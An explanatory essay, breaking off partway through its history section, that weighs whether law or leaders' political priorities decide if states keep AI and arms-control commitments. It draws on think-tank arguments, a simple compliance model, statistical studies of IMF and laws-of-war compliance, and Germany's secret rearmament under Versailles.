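# Whether law or politics decides if states without the rule of law obey AI restrictions

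## The claim and how it can be tested

An artificial intelligence (AI) restriction is any limit a government sets on how people build or use AI, whether through a domestic rule, an announced policy or an international agreement. Some restrictions apply to companies, such as a rule about what a chatbot may tell its users. Others apply to the state itself. For example, a government may promise human control over its weapons, meaning that a person rather than a machine makes specified decisions about the use of force.

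A government that holds back a weapon or slows an industry risks losing military or economic ground to rivals that do neither. That expected loss is the competitive pressure on the restriction. Several defence and technology analysts, mostly in the United States, hold that a restriction survives this pressure if courts can make the government keep its commitments, but that rulers who are above the law will drop it once it puts them at a disadvantage. If these analysts are right, an AI agreement between the United States and China would restrain only the United States.

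### Rule of law and rule by law

The rule of law is an old ideal without a settled definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), its basic demand is that people in authority exercise power within established public norms and answer through law when someone suspects them of overstepping. That requires independent judges, accountable officials and transparent public business. Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal also includes property rights, human rights or a presumption of liberty. For the narrower issue raised by arms treaties and AI rules, the rule of law can be defined as a condition in which courts and other independent bodies can hold the government itself to published rules.

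Rule by law can look much like the rule of law to an ordinary company or citizen. In the usual sense of the term, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes and then criticises in *Rule by Law* (2019), a regime uses law and legal institutions to control its population but does not let anyone use law to control the regime. Such a state may have thousands of statutes, busy courts and strict regulators, and a firm that breaks an AI rule there can expect a fine or worse. But no one can penalise the leadership for waiving the rule. A state without the rule of law is therefore one in which no independent body can reliably stop the leadership from breaking its own rules.

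The word "reliably" makes this a matter of degree, and there are good reasons to keep it one. Even rule by law limits the ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state whose orders are not general, clear, public and fairly stable is not ruling through law at all, so a ruler who wants the benefits of law has to accept some of its constraints. Waldron thinks the phrase "rule by law" deserves more respect than it gets, because taken literally it describes a regime willing to submit to legality. He finds a spectrum of such submission, some of it demanding. Other theorists in the encyclopedia's survey place legal orders along a "continuum of legality", or write of "partial rule of law states" whose law protects some people and fails others.

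Law can also bind a government more tightly on some subjects than on others. Courts may rule against a ministry in a contract dispute but never hear a case about a secret weapons programme. So a country's general reputation for legality is at best a rough guide to how firmly law constrains its leaders on military AI.

The best-known attempt to measure the rule of law is the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index (2025), which draws on surveys of the public and of legal experts in 143 countries and jurisdictions. The index defines the rule of law broadly. eucrim's *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline* lists its principles as accountability, just law, open government and accessible justice, with 44 indicators in eight groups. Only one group, constraints on government powers, comes close to the narrow definition above, and a country's rank on it can differ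 from its overall rank. According to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), New Zealand ranked seventh overall in the 2026 edition, with a score of 0.83 out of 1, but fourth on constraints and nineteenth on order and security. The World Justice Project ranked the United States 27th overall in 2025 and 36th on constraints.

Countries also move up and down the index, and 68% of them fell in the 2025 edition. The United States had the sixth-largest fall, according to Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*, and Russia was among the five countries that fell further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the methods behind such indexes contentious at best, and a difference of a few places is too small to rely on. Still, the ranking helps correct any argument that divides the world into states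 that law binds and states that it does not. The United States, usually the example of a lawful state in this debate, is some way from the top.

### What the advocates argue

An early version of the claim was a response to the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Thomas Callender was then a defence fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, Callender (2017) argued that a ban would be symbolic at best, because it would restrain only "lawful nations" while rogue states and armed groups built the weapons anyway.

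Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, was more careful. In TIME the same year, he described autonomous weapons as a security dilemma in which all countries might be better off without them, but each has reason to fear being the only one to hold back. He noted that some despots have used chemical weapons despite wide condemnation. If autonomous weapons turned out to give a decisive advantage in war, he argued, nothing could be worse than a treaty that took them away from "those who care for the rule of law" and from nobody else. He did not assert that they would give such an advantage.

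The fullest statement of the claim is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), in which Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat. Domestic law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so the Chinese leadership can count on Americans to obey a treaty, more or less, while the Communist Party ensures that nobody in China does. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, and gains from anything that slows the country in the lead. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the article's middle section, on the current state of AI. They wrote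 the sections containing the argument about law and cheating themselves.

They argue that in a state without the rule of law, "politics takes precedence over adherence to controls and restrictions", especially towards a competitor or adversary. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under the nuclear treaties of the Cold War as evidence. By contrast, they say, America's own institutions ruled out cheating while an agreement was in effect.

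Dodge and Hochberg supply a mechanism that Callender and Scharre leave out, domestic enforcement. "Lawful nations" and "those who care for the rule of law" describe an attitude, which a dictator might have and an elected president might lack. Domestic enforcement is an institution in which a treaty becomes part of national law or policy, officials need money and written authority to act against it, and auditors, legislators, judges and journalists each have some chance of noticing and objecting. Researchers can look for these things in a given country and see whether they worked. They can also see where enforcement would be weak. For example, a judge can rule only on a case that someone is able to bring, and few people can bring one about a classified programme.

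The second motive in their account applies whether or not a country has independent courts, because a country that is behind in AI gains from a limit that stops the leading country from advancing. If China backs AI limits because it is behind, that is ordinary bargaining, and a democracy in the same position might do the same.

Before a 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the R Street Institute, another American think tank, made a related case in *AI Dialogue with China* that did not rely on courts. The paper describes two ways in which limits between great powers fail. One is lawful exit, in which a state leaves openly by the procedure that the rule allows. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system this way in 1934 and built what it liked, after the other parties had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The other is covert violation, in which a state secretly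 breaks a rule it still claims to accept. The Soviet Union did this when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme.

The R Street Institute attributes both failures to the difficulty of verification and how little states lose by defecting. Verification means the inspection, monitoring and data exchange by which other parties check compliance. This explanation fits the Soviet case well but the Japanese case poorly, because Japan announced that it was leaving the treaty. Inspectors could not have told the other navies anything more important than that, so better monitoring was not an obvious remedy.

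These writers draw different policies from similar premises. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China the technology and move as fast as it can. The R Street essay recommends talks, hotlines and voluntary norms, but advises against signing anything enforceable. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a milder European version from cep, argues that Western rules on human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments, because otherwise the side that limits itself bears the disadvantage alone. This worry about one-sided restraint leads cep to seek a verifiable agreement, but it leads Dodge and Hochberg to reject one, since they think that proprietary AI models make effective verification impossible.

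### The rival thesis

A competing thesis holds that the type of government shapes what a state declares about military AI but has little effect on what the state does. A group of democracies may write long rules and exempt its armed forces from them. A one-party state may endorse a ban in principle but define the banned weapon so narrowly that the ban covers nothing it wants to build. Both call their own use of AI responsible, but both have also concluded that military AI is a strategic necessity, and their armed forces act on that conclusion.

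Some diplomatic behaviour fits the thesis. In 2026 the United States and China both declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports, and China accompanied its refusal with language about prudence, responsibility and "human-centered" military AI. Two very different political systems made the same choice. But refusing to sign only states a position. The thesis still needs evidence on whether the two armed forces will behave alike once a limit exists and works against their interests.

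The advocates' claim and the rival thesis both predict that competition will defeat limits on military AI in China and Russia. They differ on the United States and Europe, where the advocates expect law to hold, while under the rival thesis it will bend or has exempted the military from the start. Evidence from authoritarian states alone cannot decide between them, because even a long list of Soviet or Chinese violations would fit both equally well.

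Dodge and Hochberg come close to the rival thesis. Near the end of their article they write that "states will undermine any meaningful international regulatory framework" that really restricts their power and standing. This claim covers all states, and if it is true without exception, the asymmetry on which the rest of their argument depends disappears. The most charitable way to reconcile the claim with that argument is to apply their own qualification, that American institutions prevented cheating while agreements were in effect, so a state with strong courts might keep a treaty scrupulously until it leaves.

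### Two claims in one

The advocates' argument has two parts, and they can come apart:

(a) The priority claim: in a non-rule-of-law state, leaders' priorities decide whether the state complies with a limit, and law does not.

(b) The competition claim: competition will turn those priorities against limits on AI.

A political priority is a goal that the leadership ranks above others and enforces through appointments, orders and punishment. The priority claim is about who decides, while the competition claim is a forecast of what they will decide. The second does not follow from the first, because leaders who are free to break a limit may still have strong reasons of their own to keep it.

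If a ruling party fears that chatbots will spread criticism of it, or that its generals will lose control of autonomous weapons, it may impose an AI restriction more harshly than any court would. No judge makes it do so, as the priority claim predicts. The restriction still survives competition because the party values control more than the growth or firepower it gives up.

States have shown this kind of restraint before. In his TIME article, the source of the line about disarming only the law-abiding, Scharre recalls that nations did not use poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, and that the United States and the Soviet Union pulled back from neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without any formal treaty. No independent court in Berlin or Moscow required it. These cases support the priority claim, since something other than domestic law produced the restraint, and they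 count against the idea that rivalry always wins. Scharre writes that weapons are easier to ban when few countries have them, people regard them with horror, and they bring little military benefit, but that it is extremely difficult to ban a weapon that countries believe to be decisive. So the forecast about AI depends heavily on how useful leaders think a particular use of AI is, and they may judge a battlefield targeting system differently from a chatbot.

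Dodge and Hochberg also allow, perhaps without meaning to, that China might keep an agreement. They write that China will take part in AI arms control only as far as its leadership expects a comparative advantage from it. A leadership that reasons this way would keep an agreement whenever doing so was to its advantage.

### The compliance inequality

A simple model shows where law, inspection and competition each enter the decision. A leadership violates a limit when

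g > p·c + d

Here g is the gain from violating, as the leadership sees it. The chance that other parties detect the violation is p, and c is the penalty they would then impose, so p·c is the expected penalty from abroad. The domestic penalty, d, comes through court orders, resignations, leaks, lost votes and anger inside the ruling party. The model simplifies reality by assuming that the leadership suffers d whether or not foreigners detect the violation, and that it judges risks only by their average outcome.

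The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Case | g | p | c | d | p·c + d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 6 | violates |
| Inspection raises p | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 2 | 14 | complies |
| Strong courts raise d | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 7 | 11 | complies |
| Larger gain, inspection only | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 2 | 14 | violates |
| Larger gain, courts only | 15 | 0.2 | 20 | 7 | 11 | violates |
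| Larger gain, inspection and courts | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 7 | 19 | complies |
| Others see the breach and do nothing | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | violates |

At the starting point, the expected penalty from abroad is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The domestic cost of 2 brings the total to 6, which is less than the gain of 10, so the leadership violates the restrictions. It would comply if inspectors raised the chance of detection to 0.6, even with the country's courts unchanged, or if the courts were strong, even without inspectors. Outside inspection might therefore substitute for domestic law, although whether anyone can inspect AI well enough is a separate and difficult question. If the gain rises to 15, neither inspection nor strong courts is enough alone, but the two together are.

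The last row shows that detection alone does not deter violations. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the other parties to Versailles knew of Germany's violations but lacked the political will to act on them. If c is zero, the product is zero however high p is. In practice, much of c is reciprocity, which means keeping a limit because the other side keeps it and answering a breach in kind. If the other side cannot or will not answer a breach, even good inspectors can only record it.

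The two halves of the advocates' argument concern different terms of the inequality. The priority claim is that in a state without the rule of law, d contains political costs but no dependable legal ones. The competition claim is that competitive pressure raises g. The two claims are independent. If the leadership in the starting case valued the forbidden technology at 3 instead of 10, it would comply even without a court and with hardly any inspection, because 3 is less than 6. Inspection can also lower g directly, because part of the gain from violating is insurance against a rival's cheating, and a leadership that can see its rival complying has less to insure against.

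For a purely domestic restriction, the foreign terms mostly drop out. No treaty partner inspects a government's own rules for its AI industry or punishes it for relaxing them, so the condition reduces to g > d. A state without the rule of law will keep such a rule for as long as its leaders want to. How it treats domestic AI rules is therefore good evidence of its leaders' priorities, but not of how they would treat a foreign inspector.

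The calculation is different for lawful exit. Detection plays no part, because everyone can see a state leave. Other parties have less justification for punishing a state that has broken no rule, though they may arm in reply. Courts add little to the government's losses at home, because leaving is legal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government would lose 6 from other states' response and 1 from domestic trouble. A government with strong courts that stood to gain 10 would then refuse to cheat (a loss of 11) but choose to leave (a loss of 7). Strong courts would change how the limit ends but wouldn't prevent it from ending. An open exit still has some value to everyone else because it gives warning. The R Street Institute judges the biological weapons case worse than the naval one because the states that complied never saw the defection coming.

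### What would count as evidence

The priority claim gains support when a state's behaviour changes with its leadership's goals while its law stays the same, when leaders break a published rule and no domestic body can stop them, or when they keep a burdensome limit that nobody could have forced on them. It loses support if courts or other independent bodies in a state without the rule of law repeatedly block a violation that the leadership wanted. Inferring leaders' priorities from their behaviour ("they complied, so they must have wanted to") makes the claim impossible to refute. Evidence of what leaders wanted has to come from elsewhere, such as budgets, appointments, internal orders, or the punishment of officials who disobeyed, and preferably from before the decision.

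For that last kind of evidence, it matters who broke the rule. A local official or a factory owner may break a rule that the leadership sincerely wants to enforce. Weak control over subordinates is a problem for any AI restriction, but it is a different problem from the leadership exempting itself.

The main test of the competition claim is when leaders abandon AI limits. It predicts that they will drop or secretly break them when rivals pull ahead or a war raises the stakes, and that less burdensome limits will outlast more burdensome ones. A leadership that kept a burdensome limit through a period of strong competitive pressure would count against the claim. The survival of an easy limit is weak evidence either way, as is a promise not to build something that no one yet knows how to build. Secrecy also makes compliance look more common than it is, because a successful covert violation looks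 like compliance until someone exposes it.

Testing either claim as a claim about the rule of law requires comparing states with strong courts to states without them. The advocates are right only if states with strong courts keep similarly burdensome limits, under similar pressure, more often than the others do. If American and European governments abandon such limits just as readily, the competition claim may still be true, but it would apply to states in general, and a country's courts would not help predict whether it will keep an agreement. A fair count has to include lawful exits, waivers and military exemptions as well as secret breaches, because counting only cheating would favour states that can change the rules openly.

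## What studies of many states find about regime type and compliance

Scholars have argued for three decades about whether states with strong courts keep their international promises more often than other states. Most of the statistical evidence is about currency controls and the conduct of war, which are far removed from AI, because researchers could compare records of both across many countries.

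The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, in *International Law in a World of Liberal States* (1995), expected governments under the rule of law, especially those with independent judges, to meet their international obligations much more often than others. Writers who share this view reason that officials who have to respect courts and constitutional limits at home will keep that habit in foreign affairs. José Alvarez, also an international lawyer, argued in *Do Liberal States Behave Better?* (2001) that the evidence did not show liberal states to be more law-abiding abroad.

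*International Law and State Behavior* (2000), by the political scientist Beth Simmons, was the first rigorous test of the theory. It found that states with a stronger rule of law complied more, as the theory predicted, but that democracies as such did not.

### A promise about currency

Simmons studied Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. Its government must, for example, let a local firm buy foreign currency to pay a foreign supplier. A government running out of dollars has an obvious reason to break this promise. New IMF members may wait as long as they like to accept the article, and many waited decades, but a country cannot later withdraw its acceptance. The IMF rarely punishes a breach, partly because members who would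 vote for a penalty worry about facing one themselves.

Her full dataset covered 133 countries for an average of twenty years each. To see which governments kept the promise, she looked only at countries that had made it and only at the years 1982 to 1995. This gave her 691 observations, each of one country in one year. She counted any restriction on current payments as a breach, even if the IMF's board had temporarily approved it, so some of the breaches she counted were legal.

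Simmons measured the rule of law on a six-point scale from a firm that sells political risk assessments to investors. The scale ran from countries where people tended to settle claims by force or other illegal means up to countries with a strong court system, sound political institutions, orderly successions of power, and citizens who settled disputes through those institutions. She then estimated how the chance of a breach changed with each factor while holding the others at their averages.

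| Change in a country's circumstances | Change in the chance of a breach (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More breaches by other countries in the region | +62 |
| Stronger rule of law | −45 |
| More capable bureaucracy | +38 |
| Healthier balance of payments | −32 |
| Higher world interest rates (countries outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies) | −30 |
| More volatile export and import prices | +28 |
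| Borrowing from the IMF | +16 |

The last row compares borrowers with non-borrowers. Every other row shows the effect of moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above it (from 2.3 to 5.7 on the rule-of-law scale). The 45-point difference is large, and it is the best statistical support for the advocates' argument.

Democracy had no detectable effect. Simmons measured it on a separate 0-to-10 scale of how competitive a country's politics were and how far its institutions constrained the chief executive. The two scales were only weakly correlated (0.27), so she could estimate their effects separately. She had expected to find no effect from democracy, because voters do not necessarily want what foreign creditors want, and popular government with weak courts can put property at risk.

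The behaviour of neighbouring countries mattered even more than the rule of law. Simmons thinks investors forgive a government for imposing controls when the whole region is doing so, since the cause is probably a general crisis and they cannot punish everyone. A government that imposes controls while its neighbours stay open looks unreliable and loses business to them. Economic competition thus encouraged compliance, whereas an arms race discourages it, because a state that breaks a limit may gain on rivals that keep it.

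The individual records she lists show a less clear pattern than the averages. Britain had restrictions in place from 1967 to 1971, Italy from 1975 to 1982 and Iceland from 1984 to 1992, all after accepting Article VIII. Saudi Arabia and Qatar had perfect records. Presumably oil exporters seldom ran short of foreign currency. If so, their rulers kept the promise because it was easy to keep. That would fit the priority claim, but keeping an easy promise is weak evidence either way.

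Simmons attributes the rule-of-law effect to governments' reputations with investors, not to judges striking down currency controls. A government with a good legal reputation has more to lose when investors see it break a promise than one that regularly ignores property rights. In the compliance inequality, much of the effect therefore belongs to the penalty from abroad rather than the domestic penalty that Dodge and Hochberg rely on. This explanation also requires investors to notice the breach, which they do quickly when they are not paid.

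### Whether treaties change behaviour or select for it

Simmons also estimated that, among countries in similar economic circumstances, those that had accepted Article VIII had a 69% chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 87% for those that had not. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country last had restrictions, and it had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

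In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein objected that countries choose whether to sign. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If those who take it differ from those who refuse, a later difference in their health is weak evidence of the drug's effect. The IMF added to this selection problem by usually urging countries to accept Article VIII only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions. Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries in those last four years already behaved like signatories.

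Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure how committed a finance minister is to open markets. Von Stein's method tries to allow for such hidden factors. In simplified form, it rests on two conditions:

- a country signs if (measured factors) + u > 0
- a country restricts payments if (measured factors) + e > 0

Von Stein estimated the second condition separately for signatories and non-signatories. The terms u and e stand for everything the researcher cannot observe that affects whether a government signs (u) and whether it restricts payments (e). A government that believes in open markets will tend to have a high u, so it signs, and a low e, so it leaves payments alone. A researcher using an ordinary regression would wrongly attribute its good behaviour to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e at −0.53 for signatories, on a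 scale from −1 to +1, which is strong evidence that governments already inclined to comply were more likely to sign. For non-signatories it was −0.34, but that could have been due to chance.

After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened out governments that did not intend to comply, because becoming a signatory took enough effort to deter them.

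Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government may sign only if it expects to comply, and then find during an unforeseen crisis that having signed gives it more to lose from a breach. They also found that Von Stein's model of signing included a variable marking the years after a country had signed. This variable predicted signing almost perfectly, and the standard method has no valid solution in that case. When they removed the correction for selection but kept the rest of her model, the estimated effect for countries a year past their last restriction rose only from about 13 points to 16. Most of the disagreement with the original study therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

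Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching 66 countries that signed with others that had behaved the same way over the previous four years and were similar in other respects. These included openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which they used as signs of political will. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

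The interval is so wide that the effect could be small or very large, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. The evidence suggests that the treaty had some effect of its own for a year or two, but does not show how large it was.

This dispute was about the effect of signing, and von Stein did not re-estimate the effect of the rule of law. Selection could still distort the rule-of-law result in either direction. Governments that favour open markets may also build good commercial courts, in which case the 45 points overstate the effect of law. But states with weak courts may have signed only when they were unusually keen to comply, in which case the difference among signatories understates it.

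An AI agreement can screen out states that plan to cheat only if joining is hard for them. Article VIII was hard for such states to accept because governments usually removed their restrictions first, where the IMF could see them do it. A declaration on responsible military AI that requires nothing before signature would not distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement intending to break it, and China's signing such a declaration would give other states no evidence against that suspicion.

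### Conduct in war

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, James Morrow (2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply with a laws-of-war treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification did not affect the behaviour of non-democracies. When both sides in a war had ratified, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's.

Morrow gave fuller figures in a book draft presented at IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one state treated one enemy in one area of the laws of war, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. The nine areas are aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians,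 cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow left declarations out of the main analysis because a state can break that rule only at the start of a war.

He and his assistants read histories and press reports, scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases with evidence specific enough to score, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

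In Morrow's article, after adjustment for the area of law, the enemy's conduct and other factors, democracies that had ratified the relevant treaty complied better than democracies that had not. The democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, below that of the dictatorships. Without the adjustment, ratification seems to make no difference. States that had ratified complied fully in 41% of cases, and states that had not did so in 40%. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified. No treaty on bombing came into force in the period, and democracies conducted most of the major campaigns.

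Morrow concludes that democracies were keeping legal obligations, not acting from a general moral restraint. This supports the advocates' account of treaties, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from democracies where they have ratified no treaty. Most existing limits on military AI are policies and political declarations, and on this evidence a democratic government may treat them much as earlier democracies treated bombing.

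The regime effect, meaning the added restraint of a democracy that had ratified, was also only the third largest. The area of law mattered most, with compliance differing by about one level on the four-level scale between the best-observed area and the worst. The enemy's conduct mattered about as much when both sides had ratified. Facing an enemy that violated freely, rather than one that complied fully, lowered a state's own compliance by about one level.

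Joint ratification made these responses to the enemy 28% to 162% stronger, and they were about as strong for dictatorships as for democracies. So the prospect of retaliation under a shared treaty restrained dictatorships at least somewhat, even where ratification alone did not. Of Morrow's results, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that a treaty with a state without the rule of law binds only the other side.

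The advocates can find support in the same chapter. The two sides' combined compliance was worst when only one of them had ratified. When that side was a democracy, it was less likely to respond to the other side's violations, although there were few such cases. Morrow writes that this implies "unilateral restraint is not a good thing."

#### Why chemical weapons come first

Ranked from most to least compliance, the eight areas in the main analysis were:

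1. chemical and biological weapons
2. ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. aerial bombing
5. cultural property
6. the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. civilians

Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. When soldiers often break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot tell whether it is seeing indiscipline or policy. It may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply, and restraint breaks down on both sides.

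If the explanation carries over to AI, limits that depend on a few central decisions should hold better than those that depend on thousands of operators. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be closer to the ban on chemical weapons. A rule that a person must properly review every target a system suggests would be closer to the rules on prisoners, because a tired or frightened crew could ignore it without being ordered to.

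Central control did not prevent violations when leaders saw a clear advantage. Morrow looked at seventeen cases in which a state committed serious violations first and unexpectedly early, and judged that in at least eleven the violator stood to gain even if the enemy answered in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had none to use in return. The United States adopted unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan shortly after Pearl Harbor, although its own merchant ships were vulnerable. Japan did not send its submarines after them in return, which gave the Americans a large advantage.

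Most first violations came early in a war, and the daily risk of one fell by more than half within the first month. If the enemy had already broken the rule, a state had about a five-in-six chance of doing so itself within five days. This pattern looks more like governments acting on an advantage as soon as a war starts than like losers acting out of desperation. It suggests that states would be most likely to break a limit on military AI in the opening days of a war.

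Morrow's scores have weaknesses. Each covers a whole war, and he had no full record of who did what first, so he inferred retaliation from how similarly the two sides behaved. Armies hide atrocities, and he had to assign a standard score for some obscure wars. The main patterns held when he dropped those wars or gave more weight to the well-documented cases.

#### Conflicting results on civilians

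In a 2006 study of the deliberate killing of civilians in interstate wars, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found no evidence that states that had joined the relevant treaties killed fewer civilians, even if those states were democracies. The killing depended instead on whether leaders thought it would help them win. This finding conflicts less with Morrow's than it seems to, because Morrow found that compliance was worst in the treatment of civilians. Still, if ratification does not restrain democracies where the most lives are at stake, the general claim that it restrains them is too strong.

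A state's conduct can vary even under the same regime. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, gives the example of Germany in the Second World War, which had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated captured soldiers very differently on its western and eastern fronts. Reciprocity may explain part of the difference, but so may Nazi racial ideology, and the two are hard to separate in a dataset of whole wars.

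In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether the laws of war create public pressure on a government to comply. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. This suggests a restraint that comes from voters and does not depend on courts.

### Differences among dictatorships

Studies that compare democracies with all other states put a party committee, a military junta and a hereditary monarch in one group. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, argued in 2008 that this hides an important difference. In many dictatorships, senior party members or officers can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, so the leader's threats can be about as credible as an elected president's. A personal dictator who has filled the army and security services with dependants has no such group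 to fear. Weeks and Christopher Way reported in 2014 that personal dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Personal dictators had a stronger motive, because they worry about foreign intervention and their own survival, and they had fewer colleagues who could stop them.

The two studies show that the domestic penalty for breaking a commitment can vary widely among states without the rule of law. A ruling party's leading members, for example, might object to a violation that endangered trade or risked war. Forecasts that treat all these states alike leave out such penalties, though the priority claim allows for them. Neither study measures compliance with AI rules, however, and making a credible threat is different from keeping a treaty.

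China is hard to classify. The Communist Party has collective bodies that could in principle restrain a leader, but China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself. If personal rule makes a government reckless, a forecast based on China's conduct in the 1990s may be too optimistic today.

### From open violations to secret programmes

Democracy is about how people choose and remove their rulers, while the rule of law is about what binds those rulers in office. The two often occur together, but an elected government can pack its courts, and Singapore has courts that investors trust although one party has governed it since before independence. Slaughter's idea of a liberal state combines elections and courts. Simmons separated democracy from the rule of law and found that only the rule of law mattered for compliance. Morrow sorted states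 by democracy, and he says his results could be explained equally well by law-abiding institutions or by leaders' fear that voters will punish them for breaking a public commitment.

The claim that democracies behave better still has defenders. *Democracies Are Better* (Nyce, 2025) attributes compliance to domestic accountability, though it starts from the gap between America's promotion of international law and its own conduct this century, including a war of aggression and the alleged torture of suspects. It is an undergraduate honours thesis built on other scholars' models, so it adds little evidence for either side.

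None of these measures shows whether a court or other independent body could restrain the leadership on a classified project. The risk firm's scale comes closest, but countries also score higher on it for orderly successions and for citizens who settle disputes peacefully. A stable dictatorship with little street violence could therefore score fairly well even if no judge could hold its generals to account.

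The larger problem is that both bodies of research mostly cover conduct that outsiders could see. Exporters know when a payment has not arrived, and residents know when their city has been bombed. The chance of detection in the compliance inequality was therefore already high, so these studies are weak evidence of what the same governments would do if it were low. Training a forbidden model in a laboratory, or updating a drone's software to remove human approval, might leave no trace abroad.

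Chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record in Morrow's data, but he scored only their use during wars and did not count weapons that a state built in secret and never fired. A government with a large illegal biological arsenal could therefore appear fully compliant. Only the record of use supports the hopeful comparison between chemical weapons and centrally controlled military AI.

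Secrecy would distort even a dataset built for hidden programmes. Closed states probably face fewer leaks, lawsuits and hostile parliamentary inquiries, so researchers would miss more of their violations and overstate their compliance. Democratic governments also keep secrets, but more people there challenge the secrecy. The true gap in compliance between democratic and closed states could therefore be wider for secret technology than for currency controls. It could also be narrower, if classification shuts out the courts and journalists who would otherwise hold democratic governments to the rules.

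A regression cannot settle which of these is right, because very few states have accepted a binding limit on a weapon they wanted and could build. The individual histories of those states provide better evidence, since archives, defectors and inspectors later revealed what the leaders had ordered and who, if anyone, had tried to stop them.

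## Germany and Japan under the arms limits of the 1920s and 1930s

Germany was a democracy for most of the years in which it violated the Treaty of Versailles, though Dodge and Hochberg cite the country as evidence that politics overrides treaties where the rule of law is missing. The treaty came into force in January 1920, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In between, the Weimar Republic had free elections, a combative press and working courts.

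### What Versailles forbade

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, submarines and an air force. An Inter-Allied Control Commission sent inspectors to oversee the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories. The limits were also part of German law. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the elected National Assembly ratified the treaty on 9 July 1919, and the official law gazette published it a week later.

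Few Germans thought the limits fair. The part of the treaty on armed forces, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles*, opens by presenting German disarmament as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, add that the American peace terms Germany accepted in 1918 implied that both sides would disarm. The victors did not disarm, and their planned world disarmament conference did not meet until 1932. This failure helped create a consensus among the German parties for rearming. The comparison with AI calls for care, partly because an AI agreement that governments negotiated as equals might not meet the same resentment.

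### Schools and factories in the Soviet Union

The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, wanted to keep German officers and engineers familiar with the forbidden weapons, and the Soviet government wanted German money and expertise. The historian Ian Ona Johnson writes in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024) that the German army set up a secret office in 1921 to place German arms firms in Soviet Russia. The next year it began investing directly in an aircraft complex outside Moscow and in chemical weapons plants near Samara.

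In 1925 the Germans leased an airbase at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow. Hundreds of pilots, mechanics and observers passed through it over the next three years, and German manufacturers tested new aircraft there. Over several summers, more than 200 German and Soviet students learned to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles at Kama, a tank school. At a third site, Tomka, the work was on poison gas, including ways to drop it on cities. The first German chemists in the gas programme travelled to Russia as employees of a "Society for Agricultural Products".

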